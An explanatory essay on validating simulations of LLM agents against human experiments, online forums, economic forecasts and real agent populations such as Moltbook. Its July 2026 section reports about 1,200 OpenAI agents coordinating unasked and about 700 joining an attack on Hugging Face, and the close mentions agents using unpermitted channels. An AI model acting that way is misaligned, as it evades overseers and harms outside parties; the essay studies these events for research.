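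Models of mixed human and AI societies need this evidence even if they use the same AI agents that companies deploy, because they still have to simulate the people who delegate to those agents, override them, vote or go on strike. In the simple equation for human resistance to AI, for example, the outcome depended on whether resistance weakens as AI gains influence, and even perfectly realistic AI agents would not settle that question. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by putting real people in their groups, but a group of 24 is much smaller than a society.

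### Three levels of agreement

A simulation can match people in the population-level outcome, in the distribution of choices across individuals, or in what individuals do in a particular situation. Suppose people in a real group cooperate 40 percent of the time on average, with some nearly always cooperating and others hardly ever. A simulation may produce the same average with agents who each cooperate about 40 percent of the time. Even if it also matches the distribution, its agents may cooperate at the wrong moments, such as after others exploit them rather than after others help them.

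Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, tested all three levels against an unusually large human experiment, described in *Gender Differences in Cooperation* (Molina, Giménez-Nadal and colleagues, 2013). On 20 December 2011, 1,229 final-year students from 42 schools in the Spanish region of Aragón played a prisoner's dilemma online for real money. Of these, 625 played on a square grid with four neighbours each, and the other 604 played on an irregular network with 2 to 16 neighbours each.

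In each round, a student chose one of two colours, one for cooperating and one for defecting, and the choice applied to all neighbours at once. Students earned 7 units from each cooperating neighbour if they cooperated and 10 if they defected. They earned nothing from neighbours who defected. Students kept the same neighbours for 51 rounds in the first phase and got new ones every round in the second.

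Molina and colleagues report that cooperation fell from 50 to 32 percent during the first phase. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), which fits a model to the same experiment, puts the starting level at about 60 percent and the later level at about 35. Either way, cooperation ended up at about the same level on both networks, although many theorists had expected more on the irregular one.

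### Agents in the students' places

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues put language-model agents on the same two networks with the same payoffs. Each agent was told what it and its neighbours had chosen and earned in the previous round, then chose again. The prompt said that the neighbours were human, which strongly affected the agents' behaviour. It also described the choices only as colours, to make the famous game harder to recognise. The human experiment had randomised which colour meant cooperation for each student, but for the agents it was always green, so a model's bias towards the word "green" could have affected the results.

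The researchers tried nine openly available models on the grid, and cooperation differed widely between them. A version of Llama 4 came closest to the students, so they used it for the remaining tests. Its average on the grid is therefore a weaker test than its results on the irregular network, which they did not use to choose the model.

On both networks, the Llama agents' cooperation dropped early and then levelled off, as the students' had. The agents also cooperated about equally often on the two networks. Their round-to-round changes corresponded only weakly to the students'. The table gives the average cooperation rate and the standard deviation of individual rates in percentage points.

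| Neighbours and network | Students' average | Students' spread | Agents' average | Agents' spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, grid | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Fixed, irregular | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
| Changing, grid | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Changing, irregular | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

On the grid with fixed neighbours, the agents' cooperation rates varied barely more than they would have by chance if all the agents were identical. If every agent had cooperated with a probability of 29.1 percent in each of 51 rounds, chance alone would have produced a spread of √(0.291 × 0.709/51), or 6.4 percentage points. The same calculation gives 6.8 points for the students, but their actual spread was 17, so they really did differ from one another. Varying the randomness of the model's replies did not change the agents' lack of variation, and the second-best model, Qwen3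 32B, had the same problem.

The agents came much closer to the students' variety on the irregular network with fixed neighbours, perhaps because they had different numbers of neighbours and so faced different situations. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues judge this case more harshly. They measured how far individual cooperation rates would have to move, on average, to turn the agents' distribution into the students'. The distance was 9.1 points, compared with 7.4 for imaginary players who all cooperate at random at the students' average rate. But the two averages in the table also differ by 9.1 points, so the agents' lower overall cooperation can account for the whole distance.

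The agents differed most clearly from the students in how they responded to their neighbours. A student's probability of cooperating changed roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who had just cooperated, with one line for students who had just cooperated themselves and another for those who had just defected. The agents' responses were nonlinear and often steeper. On the fixed grid, agents that had just defected reacted to cooperating neighbours in the opposite direction from the students. For agents that had just cooperated, the probability of cooperating again differed from the students' by 39 percentage points on average. Twenty repetitions produced nearly the same curves, so the differences were not due to chance.

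Because some of the students may have played at random, the researchers replaced a fifth of the agents with ones that did. This reduced the error from 39 points to 25, but the reaction after defection was still reversed. They chose one fifth after trying several shares, so the improvement is a result of calibration.

### Why a matching total is not enough

A researcher forecasting average cooperation among another group of students in the same game may not care how the students make their decisions. A new policy, however, changes the situations people face, so a forecast of its effects depends on how they respond.

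Suppose each person cooperates with probability a + bx, where x is the share of people who cooperated in the last round. Cooperation settles where x = a + bx, which gives

x = a/(1 − b).

Suppose each person cooperates with probability a + bx, where x is the share of the population that cooperates. Cooperation settles at 40 percent both for real people with a = 0.36 and b = 0.1 and for simulated people with a = 0.12 and b = 0.7, although the simulated people react much more strongly to one another. If a new contract then obliges a fifth of the population always to cooperate, cooperation settles where x = 0.2 + 0.8(a + bx), which is 53 percent for the real people and 67 percent for the simulated ones. A simulation checked only against the original 40 percent would therefore predict a gain of 27 percentage points, when the real gain is 13.

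*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) contrasts the imitation rules of many theoretical models with what people did in network experiments. Some people mostly cooperated, some mostly defected, and many were "moody" conditional cooperators, whose response to their neighbours depended on their own last choice. The structure of the network has a large effect on cooperation if players imitate, but no effect with the mixture of behaviours seen in people. A modeller could therefore adjust an imitation model until it matched human cooperation on a grid, then wrongly advise an employer to rearrange who works with whom to increase cooperation.

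### A simulated forum and a real one

Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, separated calibration from validation more carefully. They simulated a technology forum on Voat, a website similar to Reddit, whose records cover its whole existence. They based the settings, such as how many users join and how often they post, on ten 30-day periods of real activity. The researchers then ran 30 simulations of 30 days each and compared them with 30 other periods from the same forum.

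The agents ran on Dolphin Mistral 24B, an uncensored model, because ordinary models tend to be too polite for a forum where people insult one another. Each agent had an age, an education, a right-of-centre political leaning, some interests and a tendency towards toxic language. It had no memory, and when it opened a discussion it saw at most three earlier messages. The agents discussed links that real users had shared.

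| Measure | Simulated forum | Real forum | Do the 99% confidence intervals overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in 30 days | 610 | 591 | Yes |
| Users active per day | 37.3 | 32.7 | Yes |
| New threads | 593 | 569 | Yes |
| Comments | 904 | 733 | No |
| Average toxicity, from 0 to 1 | 0.143 | 0.119 | No |
| Core users, as a share of the largest connected group | 19.6% | 5.1% | No |

The first three rows describe the size of the forum, which the researchers had calibrated, so their agreement means that the settings also worked for other months on the same forum. Overlapping intervals are also a lenient standard. Real activity varied so much that the interval for new threads runs from 495 to 642, so a simulation could be quite far off and still pass. Tomašević and colleagues therefore claim only coarse agreement.

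Some of the closer matches contain errors that cancel out. Average toxicity was 20 percent too high, but the agents' opening posts were 3.8 times as toxic as real ones, while their comments were about 15 percent less toxic. The largest connected group of users was almost the same size, with 406 members in the simulation and 414 on Voat, but it made up 66.5 percent of the simulated network of 610 users and 85.3 percent of the real network of 486.

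The simulation had too few very active users. On Voat, the busiest 1 percent typically started 30 percent of the threads, compared with 5 percent in the simulation. Repeated exchanges also occurred in 8.7 percent of connections between users on Voat, but only 5.9 percent in the simulation. Tomašević and colleagues attribute these differences to their design, which limited how much an agent could do in each round and gave it no memory of earlier opponents or friends. A forum operator who used this simulation to test a ban on the busiest 1 percent would expect to lose 5 percent of threads, when the real loss could be about 30 percent.

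Of the topics discussed in the simulation, 99.6 percent had a close counterpart on Voat. This match is unsurprising, because the researchers had supplied both the links and a list of interests.

### Do language models make validation harder?

Few simulations are tested as thoroughly as these two. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies in which interacting language-model agents represent people. Fifteen studies offered only subjective validation, in which the researchers, paid online workers or another language model judged whether the agents seemed believable, or the researchers argued that the results resembled a known social pattern. In 22 studies, it was the only main method. Most relied on a single run. Zhou and colleagues' later audit found a high failure rate on realism, which suggests that little has improved.

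Larooij and Törnberg also object that quantitative comparisons often test the wrong thing. Researchers may build a simulated social network to study a recommendation algorithm, then validate it by checking whether the agents write like real users. That comparison is irrelevant unless the algorithm responds to writing style. The researchers would need to check when users react to one another and how the algorithm changes those reactions.

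The journal article *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* argues that language models make an old problem worse. Critics of rule-based models had long complained that modellers could adjust enough assumptions to fit almost any data. A language model adds billions of parameters that nobody can interpret. It can portray social groups as stereotypes, or reproduce a historical event from its training text instead of generating it through the simulation. It is also expensive to run, which discourages the repeated runs that would expose such faults.

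According to Larooij and Törnberg, readers can trust a rule-based model if it fits detailed data closely, or if it is so simple that they can see why the outcome arises, as in Schelling's model of segregation. They doubt that simulations with language models can meet either condition. This is too pessimistic for some small experiments. De Marzo and colleagues could not explain why a language model followed the majority, but they measured how strongly it did and predicted the group's behaviour from a single curve. That approach becomes impractical once agents hold open-ended conversations, which are the main reason for using language models.

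Simulation builders can reply that most of these faults lie in current practice and can be fixed. Tomašević and colleagues offered their study, which had 30 runs and a proper comparison, as a response to the review, and they linked several mismatches to specific design choices. Rule-based agents are also a weak standard of comparison. Anyone can read their rules, but modellers have often made them up, as Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge. A language-model agent can at least take part in the same experiment as a person, so researchers can measure where it goes wrong.

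The most demanding test would compare each agent with the particular person it represents. Larooij and Törnberg note that this requires data on individuals, for example from surveys linked to a simulation. Researchers could also interview people at length, give each agent the transcript of one person's interview, then ask the agent and the person the same new questions. A fair score would take into account how consistently the person answers. Suppose people repeat 80 percent of their answers two weeks later, and their agents match 60 percent of the original answers. The agents are then three quarters as accurate as the people themselves at reproducing those answers. This would be much better evidence against the complaint about stereotypes than a judgement of believability. It would still reveal little about how the agents influence one another, which a simulation of society depends on.

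*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned 15 studies of people into 30 tests of attitudes, behaviour and the relationships between measures, such as whether older people care more about security. Twelve language models averaged between 50 and 64 points out of 100, and newer or larger ones were not reliably better. Some set-ups scored above 95 on individual behaviour tests, but high benchmark scores also need a closer look before they are taken as strong support for simulated people.

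The formula for those tests suggests otherwise. Let r be the ratio between how often agents show the behaviour in one experimental condition and how often they show it in the other. If r is between 1 and 100, the score is

50 + 50 × ln(r)/ln(100).

Agents that get the direction of a human effect right can raise their behaviour scores on the benchmark by exaggerating it, because the formula doesn't include the size of the human effect. Agents that ignore the experimental change have r = 1 and score 50, and a score of 95 requires the behaviour to be 63 times as common in one condition as in the other. If 50 percent of people disclosed something on a formal website and 70 percent on a casual one, agents that matched those rates exactly would score 54, while agents that reacted far more strongly in the same direction would score much higher.

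### Models that forecast the economy

Rule-based models of whole economies have passed a stricter test, forecasting. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) treats a 2023 agent-based model of Austria by Poledna, Miess, Hommes and Rabitsch as the turning point, because its forecasts of economic output were competitive with those of the International Monetary Fund, the OECD and Austrian forecasters. *BeforeIT.jl* (2025), a paper on software that runs the model, reports that the model's short-term forecasts were also competitive with those of two standard methods, vector autoregression and DSGE. Vector autoregression predicts several economic series from their past values, while DSGE calculates how an economy would develop if households and firms made optimal decisions.

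"Competitive" here means about as good as the competing forecasts, which are not very accurate. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* gives the typical error of OECD forecasts as about 1.5 percentage points, and cites research in which DSGE models did no better than simple statistical methods when forecasting more than one quarter ahead. Still, the Austrian model could clearly have failed the test. Researchers at the Bank of Canada and the Bank of Italy have since built on it. Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, added housing markets and more varied households, calibrated the extended model for all 38 OECD countries, and tested it on data they had not used for fitting.

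Economists can run such tests partly because governments collect so much data. Input-output tables, for instance, record what each industry buys from every other. A modeller can take many settings directly from these tables and from household statistics, so fewer are left to adjust to make the forecasts look right.

Output figures also arrive every quarter, so a model can be tested many times. A model that is no better than the benchmark has a 50 percent chance of beating it once, but only a 2 percent chance of beating it in at least ten of twelve independent comparisons. Quarters are not fully independent, since a model that misses the start of a recession will probably miss the next quarter too. Testing the same model in many countries provides more comparisons, but these are not fully independent either, because recessions often cross borders.

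Economists usually fit a model to data up to a certain date and test its predictions against later years that have already happened. This is a weaker test than publishing a forecast in advance, because a researcher who knows the outcome can drop the versions of the model that missed it. The problem is much more serious for language-model agents. Their training text may describe the years they are supposed to predict, so a correct answer could be recalled from that text rather than predicted. Only events after the end of the training data provide a clean test.

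In a model of a society gradually losing influence to AI, some of the human behaviour recurs, even though the process as a whole can't be repeated. Companies regularly decide which tasks to hand over to AI, officials accept or override its advice, and workers whose jobs are partly automated decide whether to strike. A modeller could publish forecasts of these decisions in advance and check whether they are more accurate than assuming that next year will be like this one.

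## Comparing simulations with real populations of AI agents

Researchers also need to compare simulated AI agents with real ones, but they have much less data for this than for comparisons with people. No statistical office counts deployed agents or records how they treat one another. The main evidence comes from a social network for AI agents, a small wiki where agents left each other notes, a security incident at OpenAI, and fuel prices set by an earlier generation of pricing software. This evidence can help test simulated results about imitation, the spread of attention and price collusion, but not models of gradual disempowerment, because none of it shows whether people lost influence after handing over decisions.

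### A social network for agents

Moltbook is a discussion site modelled on Reddit that opened in late January 2026. People can read it, but only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent active on its owner's computer and wakes it at regular intervals. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), De Marzo, Marin and Garcia collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments up to 6 October. These came from 184,909 agents, only about 12 percent of the 1.5 million that the site claimed were registered. Activity peaked at about 124,000 agents a week during the launch and then fell to less than a tenth of that.

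Researchers disagree about how many people are behind the agents. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) counted 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles, nearly all with a single agent. Wiz counted registrations in early February, most of which never led to a post, while Zerhoudi's team used profiles collected up to 9 March. The team concludes that there were no bot farms, but 71 percent of the X accounts had neither a custom picture nor a description, so one person could have opened many of them.

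Popularity on Moltbook is heavy-tailed, meaning that most posts attract little attention and a few attract an enormous amount. De Marzo and his co-authors fitted a curve to posts with at least 100 comments and found that posts with ten times as many comments are about 17 times rarer. On Reddit they are only five to eight times rarer, so extreme hits are somewhat less common on Moltbook. New comments also become less frequent as a post ages, in roughly the way researchers had found on Twitter.

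On Reddit, upvotes grow in proportion to comments, but a Moltbook post with ten times as many comments has only about six times as many upvotes. Zerhoudi's team points out that the site's checklist for agents told them to comment but did not include voting. This can't fully explain the difference because, as De Marzo and colleagues note, a general reluctance to vote would lower the number of upvotes for small and large discussions alike and leave the growth proportional. They tested four other explanations, rejected them all, and consider the cause unknown.

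Attention is concentrated on a few agents. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one agent has everything. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a coefficient of 0.992 for upvotes in the first 12 days, compared with 0.601 for posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a lower value for upvotes over 40 days, but give it as 0.901 in one place and 0.931 in another. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) reports that a core of 0.9 percent of agents held a large share of all connections.

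The agents may not have built this hierarchy themselves. The agent with the most karma, the site's measure of reputation, had written only four posts, so its standing is very unlikely to have come from taking part in discussions. Spam also distorts the totals. De Marzo's team excluded 0.8 percent of posts because bots had flooded them, and those posts held about half of all stored comments.

### One-way conversations

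When agent A comments on a post by agent B on Moltbook, B rarely comments on a post by A. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) also measured how often agents reciprocate in this way, and the results differ by a factor of three across studies. Measurements of discussion depth differ even more.

| Study | Period in 2026 | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and colleagues | 28 January to 8 February | Reciprocal links, using only direct comments on posts | About 1% |
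| Li | 27 January to 10 February | Reciprocal links, using 11.6% of all comments | 1.09% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | Reciprocal links | 3.3% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | Discussions in which no comment got a reply | 85.6% |
| De Marzo and colleagues | 27 January to 6 October | The same, for discussions with 25 to 99 comments | 13.2% |

Longer periods give agents more time to return a comment, which may explain part of the rise in reciprocity. Missing data also lower measured reciprocity. If a researcher captures a random tenth of all links, only a tenth of the reciprocal links in the sample will still look reciprocal. Correcting Li's figure for this would raise it to about 9 percent. The correction is rough, because Li did not collect comments at random, but the result would still be far below the 22 to 60 percent that Zerhoudi's team cites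 for human platforms. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compares agents directly with Reddit users and also finds less reciprocity among the agents.

The two figures for discussions without replies are compatible because they describe different discussions. Half of the discussions in Zerhoudi's data had at most two commenters, which left little opportunity for replies, and the data collection missed some nested comments. Discussions get wider as they grow but hardly any deeper. Long ones usually contain some replies, but their median depth is only three levels.

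Some of this behaviour may come from the site's instructions rather than the agents' interactions. Agents regularly download a checklist from Moltbook and follow it, so they share part of their prompt, like the agents in the two-server experiment. Zerhoudi's team recovered archived versions of the instructions and compared agents' behaviour before and after six changes. When the site limited what new agents could do, their average number of actions on the first day fell from 33 to 4.

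The effect of another change is much less certain. On 14 February the site banned cryptocurrency promotion in its largest community, and cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83 percent, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day. But all other posts in the community fell by about 79 percent at the same time, so the cryptocurrency share fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 percent, and the ban itself may have done very little.

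### Do the agents change one another?

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents adapt to the responses they get. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive batches of ten and checked whether the next batch was closer in meaning to the high-scoring posts than to the low-scoring ones. The results looked the same when they shuffled the scores at random. They also compared an agent's 20 posts before and after it commented on somebody else's post. The later posts moved no closer to that post than to a random one from the same day. No agents stayed influential for long.

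This is good evidence against strong, lasting influence among very active agents in February. But the second test requires 40 posts by the same agent, and the median agent in Sodano's data had written two. A comparison of overall meaning could also miss an agent that picked up a single word or habit. Researchers also disagree about whether the agents could remember their encounters. Li, Li and Zhou list Moltbook as a platform whose agents have memory, while Zerhoudi's team describes them as having none between sessions. Owners configure their own agents, so memory probably varies from one agent to another.

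*Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) used almost 2.9 million posts and found that negative posts had a short-lived effect. They drew many more replies than other posts, but the replies were mostly neutral, and the study found little sign that negativity spread from one day to the next.

These results weaken a warning by De Marzo's team that misinformation could persist on Moltbook indefinitely and reach everyone through its best-connected agents. The warning relies on an epidemic model, which assumes that contact can pass on an infection and that connections follow a strict power law. On Moltbook, commenting on a post usually has no measurable effect on an agent's later posts, and Sodano's team found that the connections don't fit a strict power law.

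### Human operators

In its first days, Moltbook made headlines because its agents seemed to have founded a religion, claimed consciousness and declared hostility to humanity. Li argues that people were behind most of this. Owners write their agents' instructions and can at any time tell an agent to post something. A security flaw also let people post directly as any agent.

To separate the two kinds of activity, Li used the timing of posts. An agent that acts on its own wakes on a schedule, so it should post at regular intervals, while a person who prompts it will disturb the rhythm. The measure is the coefficient of variation,

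CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap.

An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts has a coefficient of variation (CoV, the standard deviation divided by the mean) of about 0.2. If the gaps are 0.1, 0.1, 12 and 3.8 hours, the mean is the same but the CoV is above 1. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 percent were autonomous, 54.8 percent were human-influenced, and 29.9 percent fell in between. The remaining 82 percent of all agents had posted too rarely to classify.

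The method probably misses many autonomous agents. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time. Its CoV is √(1 − p), so the method counts it as autonomous only if it posts more than three quarters of the times it wakes. If it posts less often, the method classes it as ambiguous, even though nobody has interfered with it.

The site also changed its schedule in the middle of Li's study. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, its instructions to agents changed on 5 February from checking in every four hours to every half hour. An agent that obeyed perfectly, with ten gaps of four hours followed by 40 gaps of half an hour, would have a CoV of 1.17, and Li would class it as human-influenced. Irregular timing can also be a sign of automation. Of the 100 busiest agents that Zerhoudi's team examined, 99 acted irregularly, but at a speed no person could match.

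Li checked the method mainly against a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent of the agents that posted had irregular timing, and Li concludes that human-influenced agents returned first. But elsewhere in the paper, Li writes that autonomous agents resumed before human operators did. Every agent needed a person to log it in, so the order of return may only show which owners were paying attention. Li had no sample of agents whose operators were known to have prompted them or left them alone, and acknowledges this limitation.

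### What remains of the claims about emergence

Li traced six of the most discussed phenomena to the agents that first posted about them, and none came from a clearly autonomous agent. This evidence is limited because timing data could classify only four of the six originators. If 15.3 percent of agents are autonomous, there is a 51 percent chance that four agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones. Other evidence is more persuasive. The share of posts with anti-human content fell to about a seventh of its earlier level after the restart, and the habit of writing about "my human" came from wording in the site's instructions.

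The stories about religion and consciousness are therefore not evidence that AI agents come up with such ideas unprompted, but there is also no proof that people wrote them. Price's team makes no claims about who or what produced the posts, which is the safer position.

The patterns in the totals have lasted better. The slow growth of upvotes and the fading of attention have persisted for eight months. De Marzo's team argues that nobody could have directed so many interactions by hand, but one person's program can control several accounts. In Li's early data, four accounts wrote 32 percent of all comments, almost all on a single day, with timing that suggests a common operator. Some early findings have not lasted. At launch, comments per post closely followed a power law, but another curve fits the full period better.

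Moltbook shows emergence in a modest sense, because no agent's instructions specify how attention will be distributed across the site. But very simple processes can produce heavy-tailed distributions, so finding them on Moltbook doesn't show that the agents have formed anything like a society. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) treats the site as a valuable large-scale testbed that offers only limited evidence about autonomy.

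Deployed agents have owners who give them instructions, so human influence on Moltbook is not in itself a defect for researchers who want to simulate such agents. But outsiders can't see those instructions, and a simulation that reproduced Moltbook's totals without them might do so for the wrong reasons.

### Copying on a wiki

A smaller population provides a closer test of laboratory results on conformity. In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on a timed test used a public wiki to leave each other questions and answers. Each agent lasted only an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards. In September, four researchers published the record, which contains what the agents wrote and what was on the page beforehand.

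De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied 1,201 usernames, which correspond roughly to agents. Newcomers chose pages, usernames and wording in proportion to what was visible. If a fifth of recent edits were on one page, for instance, about a fifth of newcomers who joined an existing page chose that one. For wording, the probability of using form A was

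P = a + (1 − a − b)s,

where s is the share of A among the examples already on the page, a is the probability of writing A without having seen it there, and b is the same for the alternative.

The evidence for the three models of these choices varies in strength. The page model used the rate at which agents created new pages, measured from the data, and its predictions closely matched the distribution of agents across pages. It predicted that 0.5 percent of pages would attract at least 40 agents, and the real share was 0.7 percent. For usernames, the researchers calibrated the rate of invention to match the number of different name parts, so that match is not evidence for the model. The wording model has two free parameters for each of 17 pairs of forms, although the abstract describes each model as having only one.

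Agents on the wiki also imitated one another outside the laboratory, but less strongly than agents in many experiments. When s rose by ten percentage points, the probability of writing the same form rose by about eight or nine percentage points. In the laboratory formula, this corresponds to a majority force a little below 1, which is too weak for one option to take over. Wording on the wiki therefore became fairly consistent within each page but differed between pages. The wiki agents also had a different task from the laboratory agents, which saw a full tally and had to pick a side. A modeller should therefore measure the strength of imitation again for each new setting.

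Agents that wrote on the same page often had the same task, which could have led them to similar wording and may explain some of the apparent copying. The logs also don't record what each agent read.

### The July 2026 incident

The largest documented case of coordination took place a few weeks later, in July 2026. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026) dates this activity to 7 to 13 July.

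None of the simulations in earlier sections had predicted this kind of coordination. The closest were De Marzo's letter games, which showed that up to 1,000 agents can agree on a choice. But the program handled all communication in those games, so they did not test whether agents would start communicating unasked, or how many would join a harmful project. The wiki record might have helped someone predict the coordination, but it became public only after the incident.

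A modeller could now adjust a simulation until 58 percent of its agents joined, but that would calibrate it to a single event. To estimate how often such coordination occurs, researchers would also need records of similar groups that did not coordinate.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

The best comparison between a simulated prediction and real data involves much simpler pricing programs. In simulations, sellers using learning algorithms had reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, examined whether margins rose at German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Their data were very detailed because German stations have to report price changes to the authorities.

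The researchers did not know which stations used the pricing software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals. Because a station might adopt the software for reasons that also affect its margin, they used adoption decisions across the whole brand to help isolate the software's effect on margins.

Margins at stations that adopted the software rose by about 9 percent on average, but only where the station had local competitors. In areas with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted it and rose by 28 percent if both did. For a station that earned 8 cents per litre, a 28 percent rise would be an extra 2.2 cents.

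If the software had raised margins simply by predicting demand better, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors. In the two-station areas, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, as one would expect if it needed time to learn.

Collusion at the petrol stations is an inference, because nobody inspected the software's strategy or forced a price cut to see whether rivals would retaliate, as researchers had done in the simulations. Fast reactions alone might discourage price cuts, because a station gains little from a lower price that its rival matches within minutes. The results support the prediction that margins rise when competitors all use such software, but they don't establish how this happens or that language-model agents would do the same.

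### A workable validation design

A company that runs many agents could test a simulation much more directly. Suppose its agents work in shifts, and each shift sees only the notes left by the previous one. The company sets up 40 separate workspaces with equivalent tasks. In 20 of them, chosen at random, the first notes call the fourth round of a task "R4". In the other 20, they call it "#4", which competed with "R4" on the wiki. After ten shifts, researchers compare how common "R4" is in the two sets of workspaces.

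The rival models predict clearly different results for this test. On the wiki, a and b added up to about 0.09 for labels that agents had invented there, so each shift should preserve 91 percent of the difference between the two sets. After ten shifts, that leaves a difference of 39 percentage points (0.91¹⁰). The laboratory formula with a majority force of 2 predicts 96 points. If agents don't imitate each other, the difference should be close to zero.

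The researchers should register the forecast before the first shift, together with the code, the model version and the planned analysis. They also need to state what would count as failure. If the share of "R4" typically varies by 20 points between workspaces with the same starting label, the standard error of the difference is

20 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 6.3 points.

Researchers could then declare that the copying model fails if the difference is below 26 or above 52 points. Each workspace counts as one independent observation, however many agents it contains. A revised model would need to be tested on new workspaces.

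Assigning the workspaces at random creates a proper comparison group, because a general change in activity would affect both sets alike. Moltbook's cryptocurrency ban shows why this matters, since the posts it targeted fell by little more than other posts.

The logs should record a verified identity for each agent, the exact model, everything the agent read, and every instruction from a person. Public data are less complete. The Moltbook records used in *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) include whether an agent's X account was verified and which model the agent claimed to use, but neither shows whether a person prompted a particular post.

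A test with harmless labels would provide little evidence about dangerous coordination, which companies can't allow in real systems. They can instead forecast an early warning sign, such as the share of agent groups that start using a channel without permission, and check the forecast by running separate groups in a closed environment. If a simulation predicts that 5 percent of groups will do this and none of 60 does, the prediction is probably too high.
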